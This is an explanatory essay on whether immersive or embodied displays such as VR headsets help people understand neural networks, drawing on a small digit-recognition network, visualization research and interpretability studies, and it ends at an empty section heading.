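# Does Immersive or Embodied Exploration Help People Understand Neural Networks?

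## What there is to see inside a neural network, and what immersion adds to a display

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the weights end up encoding, and a finished network doesn't come with an explanation of how it reaches its answers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs.

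People who try to understand neural networks look at a lot of pictures, mostly diagrams of connections and clouds of points. Some researchers and tool builders hope these pictures would help more if the viewer could stand inside them. A headset (a head-mounted display for virtual, augmented or mixed reality, together "XR") can surround a person with a drawing of a network's layers, and *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality* (2023) reviews several tools of this kind. Whether anyone understands the network better afterwards depends partly on what there is to draw, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to describe completely.

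### One digit through a small network

The beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, trains a network to recognise handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The next layer has 128 "hidden" units, so called because they are neither input nor output. Each hidden unit has its own set of 784 weights, one for each input value. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. This output is called the unit's activation. Ten output units, one per digit, then each compute a score from a weighted sum of the 128 activations, and a final formula turns the ten scores into probabilities.

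The first image in the test set is a 7. The trained network gives 7 a probability of 99.995 per cent and 3, the runner-up, 0.005 per cent. Over all 10,000 test images, which were not used in training, it is right 97.8 per cent of the time.

One option is to draw the weights in a node-link diagram, which shows each unit as a dot and each weight as a line between two dots. For this network, that means 922 dots and 101,632 lines (784 × 128 into the hidden layer, plus 128 × 10 out of it), which look like a solid grey band on a page. Because the weights stay fixed once training ends, the diagram is the same for every image and doesn't show how the network processed this particular 7.

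For that one needs the activations. The 7 produces a list of 128 numbers, one per hidden unit, and a list of 128 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 128 dimensions. This is the layer's activation space. Another image gives another point, and the test set gives a cloud of 10,000 of them, in which two images lie close together when the hidden layer treats them alike. (Since no hidden unit outputs less than zero, the whole cloud sits in the one corner of the space where every coordinate is zero or more.)

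The third candidate is harder to picture. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space. The digit network has an easy example built in. Write the activations as h₁ to h₁₂₈ and the weights running into the output unit for 7 as w₁ to w₁₂₈. The score for 7 is then

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈ + a constant.

The list of weights is a direction in the 128-dimensional space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the higher the score for 7. Researchers also search for directions that nobody labelled in advance, which might include one for a closed loop or one for a horizontal stroke at the top.

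Researchers look at directions rather than single units because a single unit often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which may be a straight direction or a curved surface of few dimensions, that meets two conditions. Its activation has to predict the presence of some concept, and it has to be causally relevant to that concept, so that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the network's behaviour in the matching way. The causal condition matters a great deal for anyone who studies a network by looking at it, because a picture of activations can at best show that the first condition is met.

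### From 128 coordinates to three

A flat plot can show two coordinates, and a 3D plot can show three. Plotting every pair of the 128 hidden units here, in a grid called a scatterplot matrix, would take 8,128 different plots. Plotting every set of three in 3D would take 341,376. So people use a projection, a drawing of high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions.

Three methods are common. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. It plots each point by its position along the first two or three of these directions. t-SNE arranges the points so that near neighbours in the full space stay near each other in the drawing, without preserving large distances. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays out the resulting web in two or three dimensions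 so that linked points are close together.

Barez and colleagues trace this practice back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small language network to follow its path through activation space, word by word. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) illustrates what people hope to learn from such drawings. It applies t-SNE to successive layers of a deep image classifier, using small pictures of clothing. Up to layer 49, the handbags form two widely separated clusters. The clusters touch at roughly layer 91, and 70 or 80 layers later only one seems to remain. The series appears to show the category "bag" forming, but t-SNE involves some randomness, so the same data can give different drawings. The pictures were "more nearly comparable" only because every layer used the same random seed.

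The data is projected into fewer dimensions before it is displayed. If PCA has reduced 128 coordinates to three, a headset and a laptop receive the same three numbers per point, and both lack the information the projection discarded, which is often a good deal. A headset can help people see the three-dimensional plot, but it can't show them the other 125 dimensions.

### What "immersive" bundles together

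Klein, Sedlmair and Schreiber (2022), in *Immersive analytics*, an overview of data analysis in immersive environments, find that definitions of immersion diverge and are sometimes fuzzy. Some writers use the word for the equipment, others for the user's absorption in the task. Bowman, Stinson and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating effectiveness in virtual environments with MR simulation*, follow the virtual-reality researcher Mel Slater in defining immersion as an objective property of the system and presence as the user's feeling of "being there". Slater's definition of immersion is useful for experiments because an experimenter can set the property. Immersion here therefore means the degree to which a display surrounds the viewer and responds to head and body movements as a real scene would.

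By that definition, immersion comes in degrees and has several parts, six of which matter for looking at neural networks. An ordinary monitor can supply more of these six than you might expect from the word "immersive".

| Ingredient | What the viewer gets | On an ordinary monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Third dimension | A depth coordinate, so each point shows three numbers instead of two | Yes, as a perspective drawing |
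| Stereopsis | Depth from the difference between the two eyes' images | Only with special glasses or a special screen |
| Motion parallax | Depth from the way near things shift more than far things when the viewpoint or the object moves | Yes, when the user turns the cloud with a mouse; following the head needs a tracker |
| Wide field of view | More of the scene at one moment | Partly, with a large screen |
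| Bodily movement | A view that changes as the person walks, leans or turns round | Only small head movements, with a tracker |
| Hand manipulation | Reaching out to grasp, turn or mark part of the data | Through a mouse, or a tracked stylus |

The last two rows together are called embodied exploration, in which the user walks, turns, reaches and grasps instead of moving a mouse. Field of view is also closely related to field of regard, which *Evaluating Display Fidelity and Interaction Fidelity in a Virtual Reality Game* (McMahan, Bowman and colleagues, 2012) defines as the total size of the visual field around the user. A headset typically shows a limited slice at any moment, but its field of regard is a full 360 degrees because the wearer can turn all the way around.

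The third dimension also has drawbacks. According to Klein and colleagues, objects hide one another along the line of sight, the right reading may depend on finding the right viewpoint, and the drawing is legible only with good depth cues. Some people cannot see stereoscopic depth.

### Why a fair experiment takes the bundle apart

Bowman and colleagues explain why comparing whole devices, such as a headset and a monitor, teaches us little. A study might find that people work faster in a CAVE, a small room whose walls are projection screens, than at a stereoscopic monitor. But it couldn't show whether the field of view, the screen size or the head tracking made the difference, so it wouldn't help predict results for the next device, which will have a different mix of features. They recommend taking one very capable system and switching its features on and off. In one of their experiments,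 they used the same hardware throughout, narrowing the field of view with blinders on participants' glasses and changing the field of regard by lighting either one wall of a CAVE or all four.

Testing the components of immersion separately reveals differences that comparing whole devices would hide. In *Effects of stereopsis and head tracking on performance*, ten people traced a computer-generated wire with a tracked stylus. Stereopsis improved only their speed, and head tracking reduced only their errors. *Studying the effects of stereo, head tracking, and field of regard* (2013) used a more demanding task, in which people inspected models of cave systems and judged whether two parts met or left a gap. Head tracking again reduced errors, as did a larger field of regard. People were faster when they had both stereopsis and head tracking. The right equipment may therefore depend on whether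 the buyer cares more about accuracy or speed.

That last result also hints that ingredients can interact. McMahan and colleagues had people play a shooting game in a six-sided CAVE under four conditions, crossing a rich or poor display with natural or mouse-and-keyboard controls. Players did best with the poor display and mouse and keyboard, or with the rich display and natural controls, and did badly in the two mixed conditions. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since the first pairing resembled an ordinary video game, the second resembled the real world, and the mixtures resembled nothing the players knew. The rich display had both stereopsis and a 360-degree field of regard and the poor one had neither, so we can't tell from the results which of the two mattered. An experimenter should therefore vary ingredients one at a time and also, where participant numbers allow,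 in combination.

A fair test on the digit network would give everyone the same 10,000 points, projection, colours, questions and amount of practice, and would let the desktop group rotate the cloud. An experiment that compares a headset with a still picture changes nearly every row of the table at once.

### What studies measure

Suppose people explore that cloud. An experimenter could ask them which group of digits lies nearest to the 4s and record their accuracy and time. Asking them to sketch the layout a week later would test their memory, and a written test on how the network works would measure learning. A questionnaire could collect self-reports of whether they enjoyed themselves and which display they preferred. A display can do well on one of these five outcomes and badly on another.

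Researchers have heavily favoured some measures over others. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Evaluation in Immersive Analytics* (Friedl-Knirsch, Pointecker and colleagues, 2024) covers 231 user studies. To assess performance, 109 measured time and 106 measured errors. To assess user experience, 121 used a questionnaire written by the experimenters. Two studies used a knowledge test. *How Do We Evaluate Experiences in Immersive Environments?* (Li, He and Kristensson, 2026) reviews 375 papers from the wider literature on immersive experience. It reports that questionnaires also dominate there, often in modified form, and that there is no consensus on which measures capture immersion best.

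Of the five, neither time nor accuracy on a perceptual task measures understanding of a network. Accuracy is necessary, since nobody can learn from a picture they misread, but a participant can correctly report that the 4s lie next to the 9s without knowing why they do or whether it matters to the output. If two displays lead to the same answer, the faster one saves time, but its users understand the network no better.

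Memory is a closer measure of understanding, although people can remember a misleading picture as firmly as a sound one. In the experiment with the blinders, participants watched a procedure in a virtual environment, rehearsed it aloud and then recited its steps without help. They remembered more with a wider field of view or a larger field of regard. What a learning score measures depends on the questions. A student who can answer "What does a hidden unit do with its inputs?" has useful knowledge of neural networks in general, but may not know how this network tells a 4 from a 9.

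Engagement and preference are not measures of understanding. They might lead to understanding by keeping people at the task for longer, but that understanding should then show up in another measure. Even objective scores can mislead. When Bowman and colleagues trained people to scan a virtual street for threats, success during training was not necessarily a good predictor of success in the assessment afterwards.

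### What it means to understand a network

Many interpretability researchers pursue "mechanistic" interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the internal parts and steps that produce it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this community does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. There is more agreement on how to test whether someone has understood a network.

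Barez and colleagues propose testing an explanation of part of a network by showing it to people and asking them to predict what the network will do with inputs they have not seen. The explanation's value is the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. The comparison is needed because some predictions are easy without an explanation. Anyone can guess that a network with 97.8 per cent accuracy will label a tidy 7 as a 7, so the cases that show whether an explanation helps are mostly the 220 or so that the network gets wrong. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which 149 people predicted an image classifier's answers for 60 images. In the control condition they saw only the image. In the other they also saw its four nearest neighbours in a two-dimensional t-SNE projection.

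The other test is intervention, which means changing something inside the network, such as deleting or amplifying a feature, to see whether it causes a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because if we know which parts are responsible for something, we can see how we might change it. In the digit network, the simplest intervention is to set one hidden unit to zero, feed in the 7 again and compare the scores. Say the unit's activation was 2.0, its weight into the output for 7 is 0.5 and its weight into the output for 1 is −0.3. We can calculate from the formula for the scores, without running the network, that the score for 7 falls by 1.0 and the score for 1 rises by 0.6. In a deep network, the change passes through many further layers, each of which can amplify it, cancel it or redirect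 it unexpectedly, so predicting the result requires knowing what those layers do.

If deleting a supposed "7 feature" makes the network worse at every digit, the feature was not specific to 7s, even if it lined up neatly with them in the cloud. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours, and comparing it with the effect of deleting the same number of parts at random.

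## Three views on whether immersion helps

People disagree about whether using a headset helps anyone pass a test of prediction or intervention. Researchers in immersive analytics, and the programmers who build headset tools for neural networks, expect it to help with at least some tasks. Many visualization researchers think people can do the same tasks faster and more accurately with flat pictures. Many interpretability researchers work as if the display matters little, since they can test an explanation without looking at a picture of the network.

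### The case for standing inside the data

Donalek, Djorgovski and colleagues argue in *Immersive and Collaborative Data Visualization Using Virtual Reality Platforms* (2014) that people are "biologically optimized" to see patterns in three dimensions, so a display that uses this ability should reveal more than one that doesn't. They were exploring catalogues of stars and galaxies with tens to hundreds of measurements per object. They compare the analyst to a geologist, who can walk through a landscape on Earth and see how its parts relate, but has to rely on mosaics of photographs to study Mars. The group therefore built a headset version of one Martian scene in which planetary scientists could kneel, turn their heads and look around the rocks.

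One weakness of the analogy is that Mars is three-dimensional, while the activation space of the digit network has 128 dimensions. Donalek and colleagues would answer that an analyst should see as many dimensions as possible, because each one improves the chance of noticing a cluster, a correlation or an outlier. Their software shows up to eight at once by giving each data point a position in 3D as well as a shape, a size, a colour and a transparency. The user can change which measurement controls which property, and doing so sometimes makes a hidden pattern obvious. But a flat plot can also use colour, size, shape and transparency, so the 3D display adds only one more dimension, depth.

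People also remember where things are. *Time to Reconsider the Value of 3D for Information Visualisation* (Marriott, Chen and colleagues, 2018) mentions the "data mountain", an early 3D desktop whose designers hoped to exploit spatial memory. Someone who has walked around the digit cloud might remember that the 4s are by the door and find them again without searching.

Donalek and colleagues write that immersion leads to "demonstrably better" perception of the shape of data, but they also write that they know of no evaluation of immersive virtual reality for abstract, high-dimensional data. Most of the successes they cite come from subjects such as fossils, brain tumours and caves, where the data already has a physical shape.

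People who build headset tools for neural networks share the same hopes. *A walk in the black-box* (Linse, Alshazly and Martinetz, 2022) presents DeepVisionVR, which lays out an image classifier like a conveyor system on a workshop floor. Each layer is a flat panel covered with small pictures of the layer's activations. The user picks up a photograph with a handheld tool, carries it to the input and drops it in, and every panel updates. The user can also request a synthetic image, which the software makes by starting from a photograph or noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the average activation of one channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image). The user can then carry the result back to the input and check that it activates that channel. This is a small experiment on the network, and it fits the idea of understanding by testing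 better than walking past the panels does.

Other builders want users to do more with their hands. *Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (VanHorn, Zinn and Cobanoglu, 2019) describes a system in which biomedical professionals assemble a network from virtual objects, and the software trains it and reports its accuracy. *An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts* (Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen) proposes that diagrams of whole networks, which are rarely used outside teaching, could help experts if they could step inside them. *SemanticGPT In-Class User Study* (Desai, 2026) describes a headset view of how the language model GPT-2 resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word.

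In *VR-ANN*, Oberhauser makes the most specific claim, that a connection is easier to follow when the lines are spread out in 3D space than when they are crowded onto a page. The largest network in the demonstration has 982 units in ten layers and, if each layer connects fully to the next, 83,500 lines, slightly fewer than the digit network. To reduce the clutter, Oberhauser lets the user select one unit and hide every line that doesn't touch it. This is sensible, but it would work just as well on a monitor. Oberhauser leaves a full user study to future work.

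### Thinking with the hands

The argument for handling data comes from a separate line of research, on how people play Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, chose the game because it leaves players no time to waste. Shapes fall one at a time, and the player can rotate each one or shift it sideways before it lands. As the score rises, the fall speeds up from about 200 milliseconds per square to about 100.

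People playing Tetris rotate shapes more often than the placement requires, and sometimes push a shape to one side of the screen and bring it straight back. On a standard account of skill, by contrast, a player sees the falling shape, encodes it in memory, works out the best place for it, plans the key presses and then carries out the plan. Kirsh and Maglio wrote a program, RoboTetris, that plays this way and makes only the moves needed to put the shape in the chosen place.

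Kirsh and Maglio argue that players use these moves to do part of their thinking, whereas the standard account treats the moves as wasted. To find out whether a shape fits a gap, a player can imagine it rotated or press a key to rotate it and look. Kirsh and Maglio call the physical rotation an epistemic action, meaning a physical action whose main function is to improve the actor's own thinking. Such an action can reduce how much the person must hold in memory, how many mental steps the problem takes, or how likely a mistake is. Putting a key in your shoe so that you remember it later is epistemic, and so is roughly sorting the nuts and bolts before you assemble something. A pragmatic action is one that brings the person physically closer to the goal.

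Immersion appeals to people who design data displays because it lets viewers replace a difficult mental operation with an easy physical one. Suppose the 4s and the 9s seem to overlap in a 3D plot of the digit cloud. Imagining the cloud from the side is hard with 10,000 points, but an immersed viewer can lean over and look.

But the Tetris players were sitting at a screen and pressing keys. If an unnecessary key press can be an epistemic action, so can turning a cloud with a mouse, and the argument then supports displays that people can manipulate, whether or not they wear them. The case for headsets also requires that bodily actions take less effort or provide more information than mouse movements. *The Value of Immersive Visualization* (Kraus, Klein and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to think this is true for some actions. In 3D modelling software, selecting a region of space with a mouse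 is awkward because the user has to translate between a flat input and a solid scene. A user wearing a headset can reach into the scene and select the region by hand, without that translation.

The underlying theory also has problems. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, report that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, which suggests that the extra moves are part of expertise. Later data from a wider range of players suggests the opposite. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argues that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that the distinction is flawed. A player who rotates a shape may well be testing a fit and moving towards it with the same keystroke. These problems don't refute the modest claim that moving things can save thought, but they make it hard to predict which movements will.

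### How much the enthusiasts claim

Some of the most careful members of this camp caution against putting everything in a headset. Kraus, who has written a good deal about virtual reality for data analysis, warns in *Assessing the Applicability of Virtual Reality for Data Visualization* (2021) that viewing a 3D pie chart through a headset doesn't make it a good chart. Immersion also doesn't require 3D charts, since a headset can surround an analyst with flat ones.

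Kraus and colleagues name four situations where they see the most promise for immersion. One is "situated" analysis, where augmented reality places information next to the object it describes, such as nutritional scores above the food in a shop. The others are work on data that is already spatial, collaboration (especially between people in different places), and presentation to an audience. Activations have no natural position in space, so a researcher exploring a cloud of them alone doesn't fit any of the four very well. Teaching a class how a network is structured does count as presentation, but Kraus and colleagues also cite a project that turned circuit diagrams into virtual landscapes and raised people's interest without improving their understanding.

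Marriott and colleagues are more hopeful about immersion for abstract data, but they too claim benefits only for certain kinds of data and tasks. They argue in part that headsets will spread regardless of what visualization researchers think, so designers will need evidence on how to use them, even if it favours a flat "billboard" hanging in virtual space.

### No unjustified 3D

Visualization researchers have been enthusiastic about 3D before. When 3D graphics workstations reached the market in the late 1980s and early 1990s, designers produced 3D trees, 3D walls of documents and the 3D bar charts still found in office software. According to Marriott and colleagues, user studies then failed to find benefits over flat versions for abstract data, and researchers became strongly sceptical.

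The best-known statement of that scepticism is "no unjustified 3D", a rule of thumb from Tamara Munzner's *Visualization Analysis & Design*. Munzner makes an exception for tasks that involve understanding the shape of something that really is three-dimensional, such as the flow of air around an object, because the benefits of 3D then outweigh its drawbacks. Using 3D for abstract data needs a much stronger justification, and Munzner advises particular care with point clouds and networks, which are the two most common ways of drawing neural networks.

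The main reason is that depth is a poor way to show a number. Munzner puts human vision at about "2.05D". We can take in thousands of points up, down, left and right with quick eye movements, but we see only the nearest surface along the line of sight and have to move our head or body, which is slower, to learn more. Munzner ranks ten ways to show a quantity, with position along a common scale first and depth sixth, behind area.

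Psychologists describe this kind of error with a power law:

perceived size = (actual size)ⁿ

For lengths on a flat surface, the exponent n is close to 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens measured an exponent of about 0.67 for depth, so doubling a distance in depth makes it look only about 1.6 times as large (2^0.67 ≈ 1.59). A viewer judging whether the 4s lie closer to the 9s or to the 7s could therefore get the wrong answer because one of the gaps extends in depth.

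It also takes time and mental effort to move around and see points hidden behind others. Perspective makes distant points look smaller, so a small dot might represent a low value or just be far away. Text is much harder to read when it tilts away from the viewer, which matters for neural networks because viewers can't tell which feature a dot represents without a readable label.

Munzner's usual remedy is to show several flat views side by side. In one example, a designer has stacked a long series of daily curves one behind another in 3D, so nobody can compare two days in detail. A better design groups similar days, colours each group on a calendar, and draws one curve per group on a single flat plot. For the digit network, the equivalent would be three flat plots, each showing two of the first three PCA directions. If the plots are linked, selecting the 4s in one highlights the same points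 in the others, and the viewer gets all three coordinates without having to look at the points at an angle.

Another of Munzner's rules, "eyes beat memory", applies to walking around a visualization. A viewer can compare two side-by-side views by glancing between them, but someone who walks to the far side of a point cloud has to compare what they see now with what they remember. The sceptics and the admirers of epistemic action disagree here about how moving affects mental effort. Turning one's head saves the effort of imagining another viewpoint, but it also removes the earlier view from sight.

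Munzner also holds that resolution matters more than immersion. She argues that pixels are the scarcest resource in a display, that abstract data doesn't need a sense of "being there", and that a desktop fits better into the rest of an analyst's work. Linse and colleagues, who built DeepVisionVR, concede that current headsets limit the detail a user can see, so they made their handheld tool double as a magnifying glass.

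None of this is a relic of the 1990s. Munzner (2025), in *Information Visualization*, a university course, still teaches the rule and gives students a rotating 3D scatterplot to criticise. A lecture by Beat Signer (2026) repeats it, with the same exception for shapes that are truly three-dimensional. (Munzner has a companion rule, "no unjustified 2D", which the fans of network diagrams should probably find more worrying. If the task is mainly reading labels, a plain list may beat any diagram, flat or solid.)

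Immersion researchers fairly object to some of the earlier evidence because the early studies showed 3D pictures on flat screens, as *A Design Space For Data Visualisation Transformations* points out. Headsets give a reason to revisit the assumptions that came out of those studies. A modern headset supplies stereopsis and head tracking, so its users have better information about depth and can look past an obstruction by moving slightly. That should reduce the problems on Munzner's list but doesn't remove them, as Kraus and colleagues admit. They also warn against a common mistake in experiments, which is to show that a 3D chart works better in a headset than on a monitor without testing a 2D chart that might have beaten both. There is also little research to draw on. Kraus, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Immersive Analytics with Abstract 3D Visualizations*, searched three decades of conference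 proceedings, followed up the references, and ended with 58 papers that put abstract 3D data in an immersive display.

### Why the display might not matter

Interpretability researchers have mostly stayed out of this argument. Oberhauser cites a review of 311 papers on XR and AI, only seven of which applied XR to a problem in AI. The view that the display matters little therefore comes more from how people in the field define understanding, and from how large their models have become, than from any stated position on headsets.

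Barez and colleagues, with their prediction test, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, with its emphasis on intervention, both judge an explanation by what people can do with it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what it calls "actionable" interpretability, has a similar practical emphasis. Its programme is to find the part of a language model responsible for something, use that part to steer the model's behaviour, and improve the model.

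A researcher can do a lot of this with a short program and no picture. For example, a program can find out which hidden units in the digit network matter for which digits by setting each of the 128 units to zero in turn, running the 10,000 test images, and recording how far accuracy falls for each digit. The result is a table of 1,280 numbers. Somebody still has to read the table, and colouring it would probably make that easier, but viewing it in an immersive environment would add nothing.

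Scale also matters. To find features in a large language model, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction in the set is a candidate feature. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes a page for each candidate, includes a set of about 32,000 for just one of the 32 layers in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 13 forty-hour weeks to look at them all.

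So AI models do much of the looking. For example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled candidate 8265 at layer 15 "concepts related to virtual reality technology and its components" after a bot requested a label. The labelling model receives pieces of text with the candidate's activation on each word or word fragment, and writes a short description of what the strong activations have in common. Researchers can also test the label without a human reader. They ask another model to use the label to predict where the candidate will be active in new text, then compare the predictions with the real activations. This is similar to Barez and colleagues' test, except that a model makes the predictions instead of a person.

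If automation works well enough, it will hardly matter whether headsets help. In principle, an AI system could also choose the interventions and run them, leaving the human to read the findings and decide whether to believe them. One could object that the human would then not understand the network, even if the AI system did. A defender of automation can answer that the human could never realistically inspect a million candidates in person, and that a tested summary is better than a beautiful view of a tiny sample.

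The best reply from people who still want humans to look at features is that automated labels miss things. In *VISTA*, White (2024) examined a candidate feature from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B that was automatically labeled "references to muscle-related subjects and terminology". White arranged thousands of inputs that activate the feature on a flat map by meaning. One cluster did concern muscles, but another contained words like "mustache", "mushroom" and "mystical", which resemble "muscle" only in form. The label was wrong about a noticeable part of what the feature responds to, and the map made the error easy to spot.

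Donalek and colleagues warned more generally a decade earlier that algorithms give misleading results if people apply them blindly to data whose shape doesn't fit their assumptions. An automated test checks only what somebody chose to test, and a picture of the data can show that they chose the wrong thing.

I find White's example persuasive as a case for looking, but it gives little support for headsets because the map is two-dimensional. Other methods are also still needed. If the feature responds to how words begin, it should also respond to "mustard", which we can test by giving the model sentences about mustard. A labelling program that described each cluster separately might also have caught the problem.

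### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about perception. Do people find clusters and judge distances in the same 3D points more accurately with a headset than with a monitor, and does either group do better than people using linked flat plots? If Munzner is right, people will do better with flat plots whenever precision matters. If headsets do help, it will most likely be in tasks where the overall shape of the cloud matters more than any one distance.

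Tracing connections is a different skill, so immersion could affect it differently. Oberhauser's claim is plausible because lines that cross on a page need not cross in three dimensions. Whether this advantage outweighs the hidden lines and tilted labels depends on how large the network is and what the viewer has to find in it.

Both camps also need to know how much structure a projection loses. If a third dimension recovers much of what two dimensions lose, immersion researchers have a reason to accept the drawbacks of depth. If two- and three-dimensional projections both lose most of the structure in 128 dimensions, the choice of display makes little difference.

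Kirsh and Maglio's argument makes it likely that people think better when they can turn and rearrange what they are looking at. But it doesn't establish whether walking and reaching have any benefits that using a mouse doesn't.

The remaining question is whether the network uses the pattern the viewer has seen. Even if a headset improved seeing, tracing and movement, and nothing were lost in projection, its wearer could still be looking at a cluster that plays no part in the network's answers.

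## Finding clusters and distances in point clouds

Perception is the easiest part of this disagreement to test. An experimenter can show people the same cloud of points in several displays, ask how many clusters it contains or which of two gaps is shorter, and check the answers. Someone could ask similar questions about the digit network, such as how many groups the 10,000 points form, or whether the 4s lie closer to the 9s than to the 7s. In most of the experiments, though, the points represented galaxies, trees or politicians, or didn't represent anything real. Hardly any used activations, although Yang and colleagues did study scatterplots of hidden layers.

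### The same clusters in four displays

*The Impact of Immersion on Cluster Identification Tasks*, by Kraus, Weiler and colleagues, compared four displays. Each of the 18 participants used all four to find and count clusters. The monitor showed either a scatterplot matrix or a 3D cube that people could turn with a mouse. The headset showed either a one-metre cube on a virtual table, which people walked around, or a three-metre cube, which they stood inside. The clusters were spheres, discs, spirals, doughnuts and similar shapes, with 1,000 or 3,000 stray points scattered among them. The points were not coloured by cluster.

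The median share of clusters missed was 16.67 per cent with the matrix, 14.29 per cent with the cube on the monitor, and 0 per cent in both headset displays. People did significantly worse with the matrix than with any of the three 3D displays, but the tests give no evidence that either headset display differed from the cube on the monitor. Kraus and colleagues report these two comparisons in the appendix, and both p-values were 1, the highest possible, after correction for multiple comparisons.

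Medians of 14 per cent and 0 per cent may not differ statistically, because the median error moves in large steps. Missing one cluster in seven is an error of 14.29 per cent, and missing one in six is 16.67 per cent. If slightly more than half the results in one display include a missed cluster, and slightly fewer than half do in another, the medians will be far apart even though the results are nearly the same. Something like this probably happened here. With only 18 people, the study could also have missed a modest advantage for the headset.

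The matrix was at a disadvantage in several ways. It was static, so nobody could select a cluster in one plot and see it highlighted in the others, as Munzner's linked views allow. Two thirds of the participants had little or no experience with scatterplot matrices. The data had exactly three dimensions, so a 3D display could show all of it at once. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the 3D displays, though they made sure that every cluster was visible in at least one flat plot. The experiment therefore supports using a 3D view that people can rotate, instead of a static matrix, to find unlabelled clusters in three-dimensional data, but it doesn't show that they need a headset.

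Average times did not differ significantly between any two displays after correction. The cube on the monitor had the lowest average, at 62 seconds, followed by the two headset displays at 72 and 75 and the matrix at 90. Adding more stray points raised the error rate by 1.3 percentage points for the cube on the monitor and by more than 5 points for each of the other displays. The uncertainty around these increases is large, but there is no evidence here that a headset makes people better at dealing with stray points.

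Kraus and colleagues also ran a surprise memory test, in which people had to recall the clusters in the last cloud they had seen. Those who had used the virtual table remembered the shape of every cluster they had found. On average, people failed to correctly recall 20 per cent of the clusters after standing inside the cloud, 33 per cent after using the cube on the monitor and 43 per cent after using the matrix. Kraus and colleagues consider their hypothesis about memory confirmed, but that conclusion is too strong because each figure rests on about four people. Each person took the test only once, to prevent practice effects.

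The video recordings offer some indirect support. All nine cases of double-counting a cluster happened at the monitor, seven of them with the matrix, which suggests that people in the headset kept better track of where they had looked. However, in five of the nine cases where someone noticed a sparse cluster but dismissed it as noise, the person was standing inside the cloud.

### Depth from a turning cloud

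If a cube on a monitor can provide most of the benefit, much of that benefit may come from depth and motion. Gruchalla, Raghupathi and Brunhart-Lupo (2021), in *Structure Perception in 3D Point Clouds*, tested this without a headset. They turned three well-known computer-graphics models (a rabbit, a teapot and a cow) into sets of points, and surrounded each with other points so that the whole cloud looked like a featureless round blob from any angle. They asked people online which shape, if any, they could see, and analysed the answers of the 128 who finished every question. People saw either three flat projections or a short animation in which the cloud turned, slid across the screen, or moved towards and away from the viewer.

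When the point cloud turned, 81 per cent of people identified the rabbit, compared with 6 per cent who saw flat projections. The teapot rose from 8 to 72 per cent and the cow from 2 to 46 per cent. Sliding the cloud across the screen raised identification of the rabbit to 20 per cent, but the other two stayed at 5 per cent or below. Moving the cloud towards and away from the viewer did not help with any of them.

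Simple geometry suggests why turning worked so much better. Suppose the cloud turns about a vertical axis at a rate ω, and a point lies a distance z in front of that axis. Ignoring perspective, the point moves sideways across the screen at a speed of

ω × z.

Points behind the axis have a negative z and move the other way. Each point's motion therefore reveals its depth, which the visual system can use to separate the rabbit from the points in front of and behind it. When the cloud only slides, every point moves in the same direction at almost the same speed, so the viewer learns much less about depth.

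Gruchalla and colleagues designed these clouds so that flat plots would hide their structure. The result therefore proves that such structures can exist, but not that they are common. The participants also had a short list of shapes to choose from, whereas someone exploring activations doesn't know what to look for. But the experiment does show that an ordinary screen can reveal depth very well without stereopsis or any movement by the viewer. In their own immersive lab, the researchers could see the shapes easily with stereopsis on or off.

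Sceptics can point to an earlier study, *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013), in which two people rated how well each class of points separated from the others in 816 scatterplots of projected data. The plots came from 75 datasets and four projection methods, and included single flat plots, scatterplot matrices and interactive 3D plots. Gruchalla and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a flat plot was often enough, and that 3D rarely helped and occasionally made things worse. Two people are a small panel, however experienced, and neither used a headset.

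Colour may help explain why these results differ. Sedlmair and colleagues coloured the points by class. If the 4s are red and the 9s are blue, one flat plot that separates the two colours is enough to show that the classes are separate, and depth adds nothing. Kraus's participants saw only the positions of the points, so depth helped them distinguish clusters that overlapped in a flat view. Someone checking whether a network separates the ten digits should therefore probably start with a coloured flat plot, while someone looking for unlabelled groups has more reason to try a 3D view.

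### Flying through the cloud or holding it

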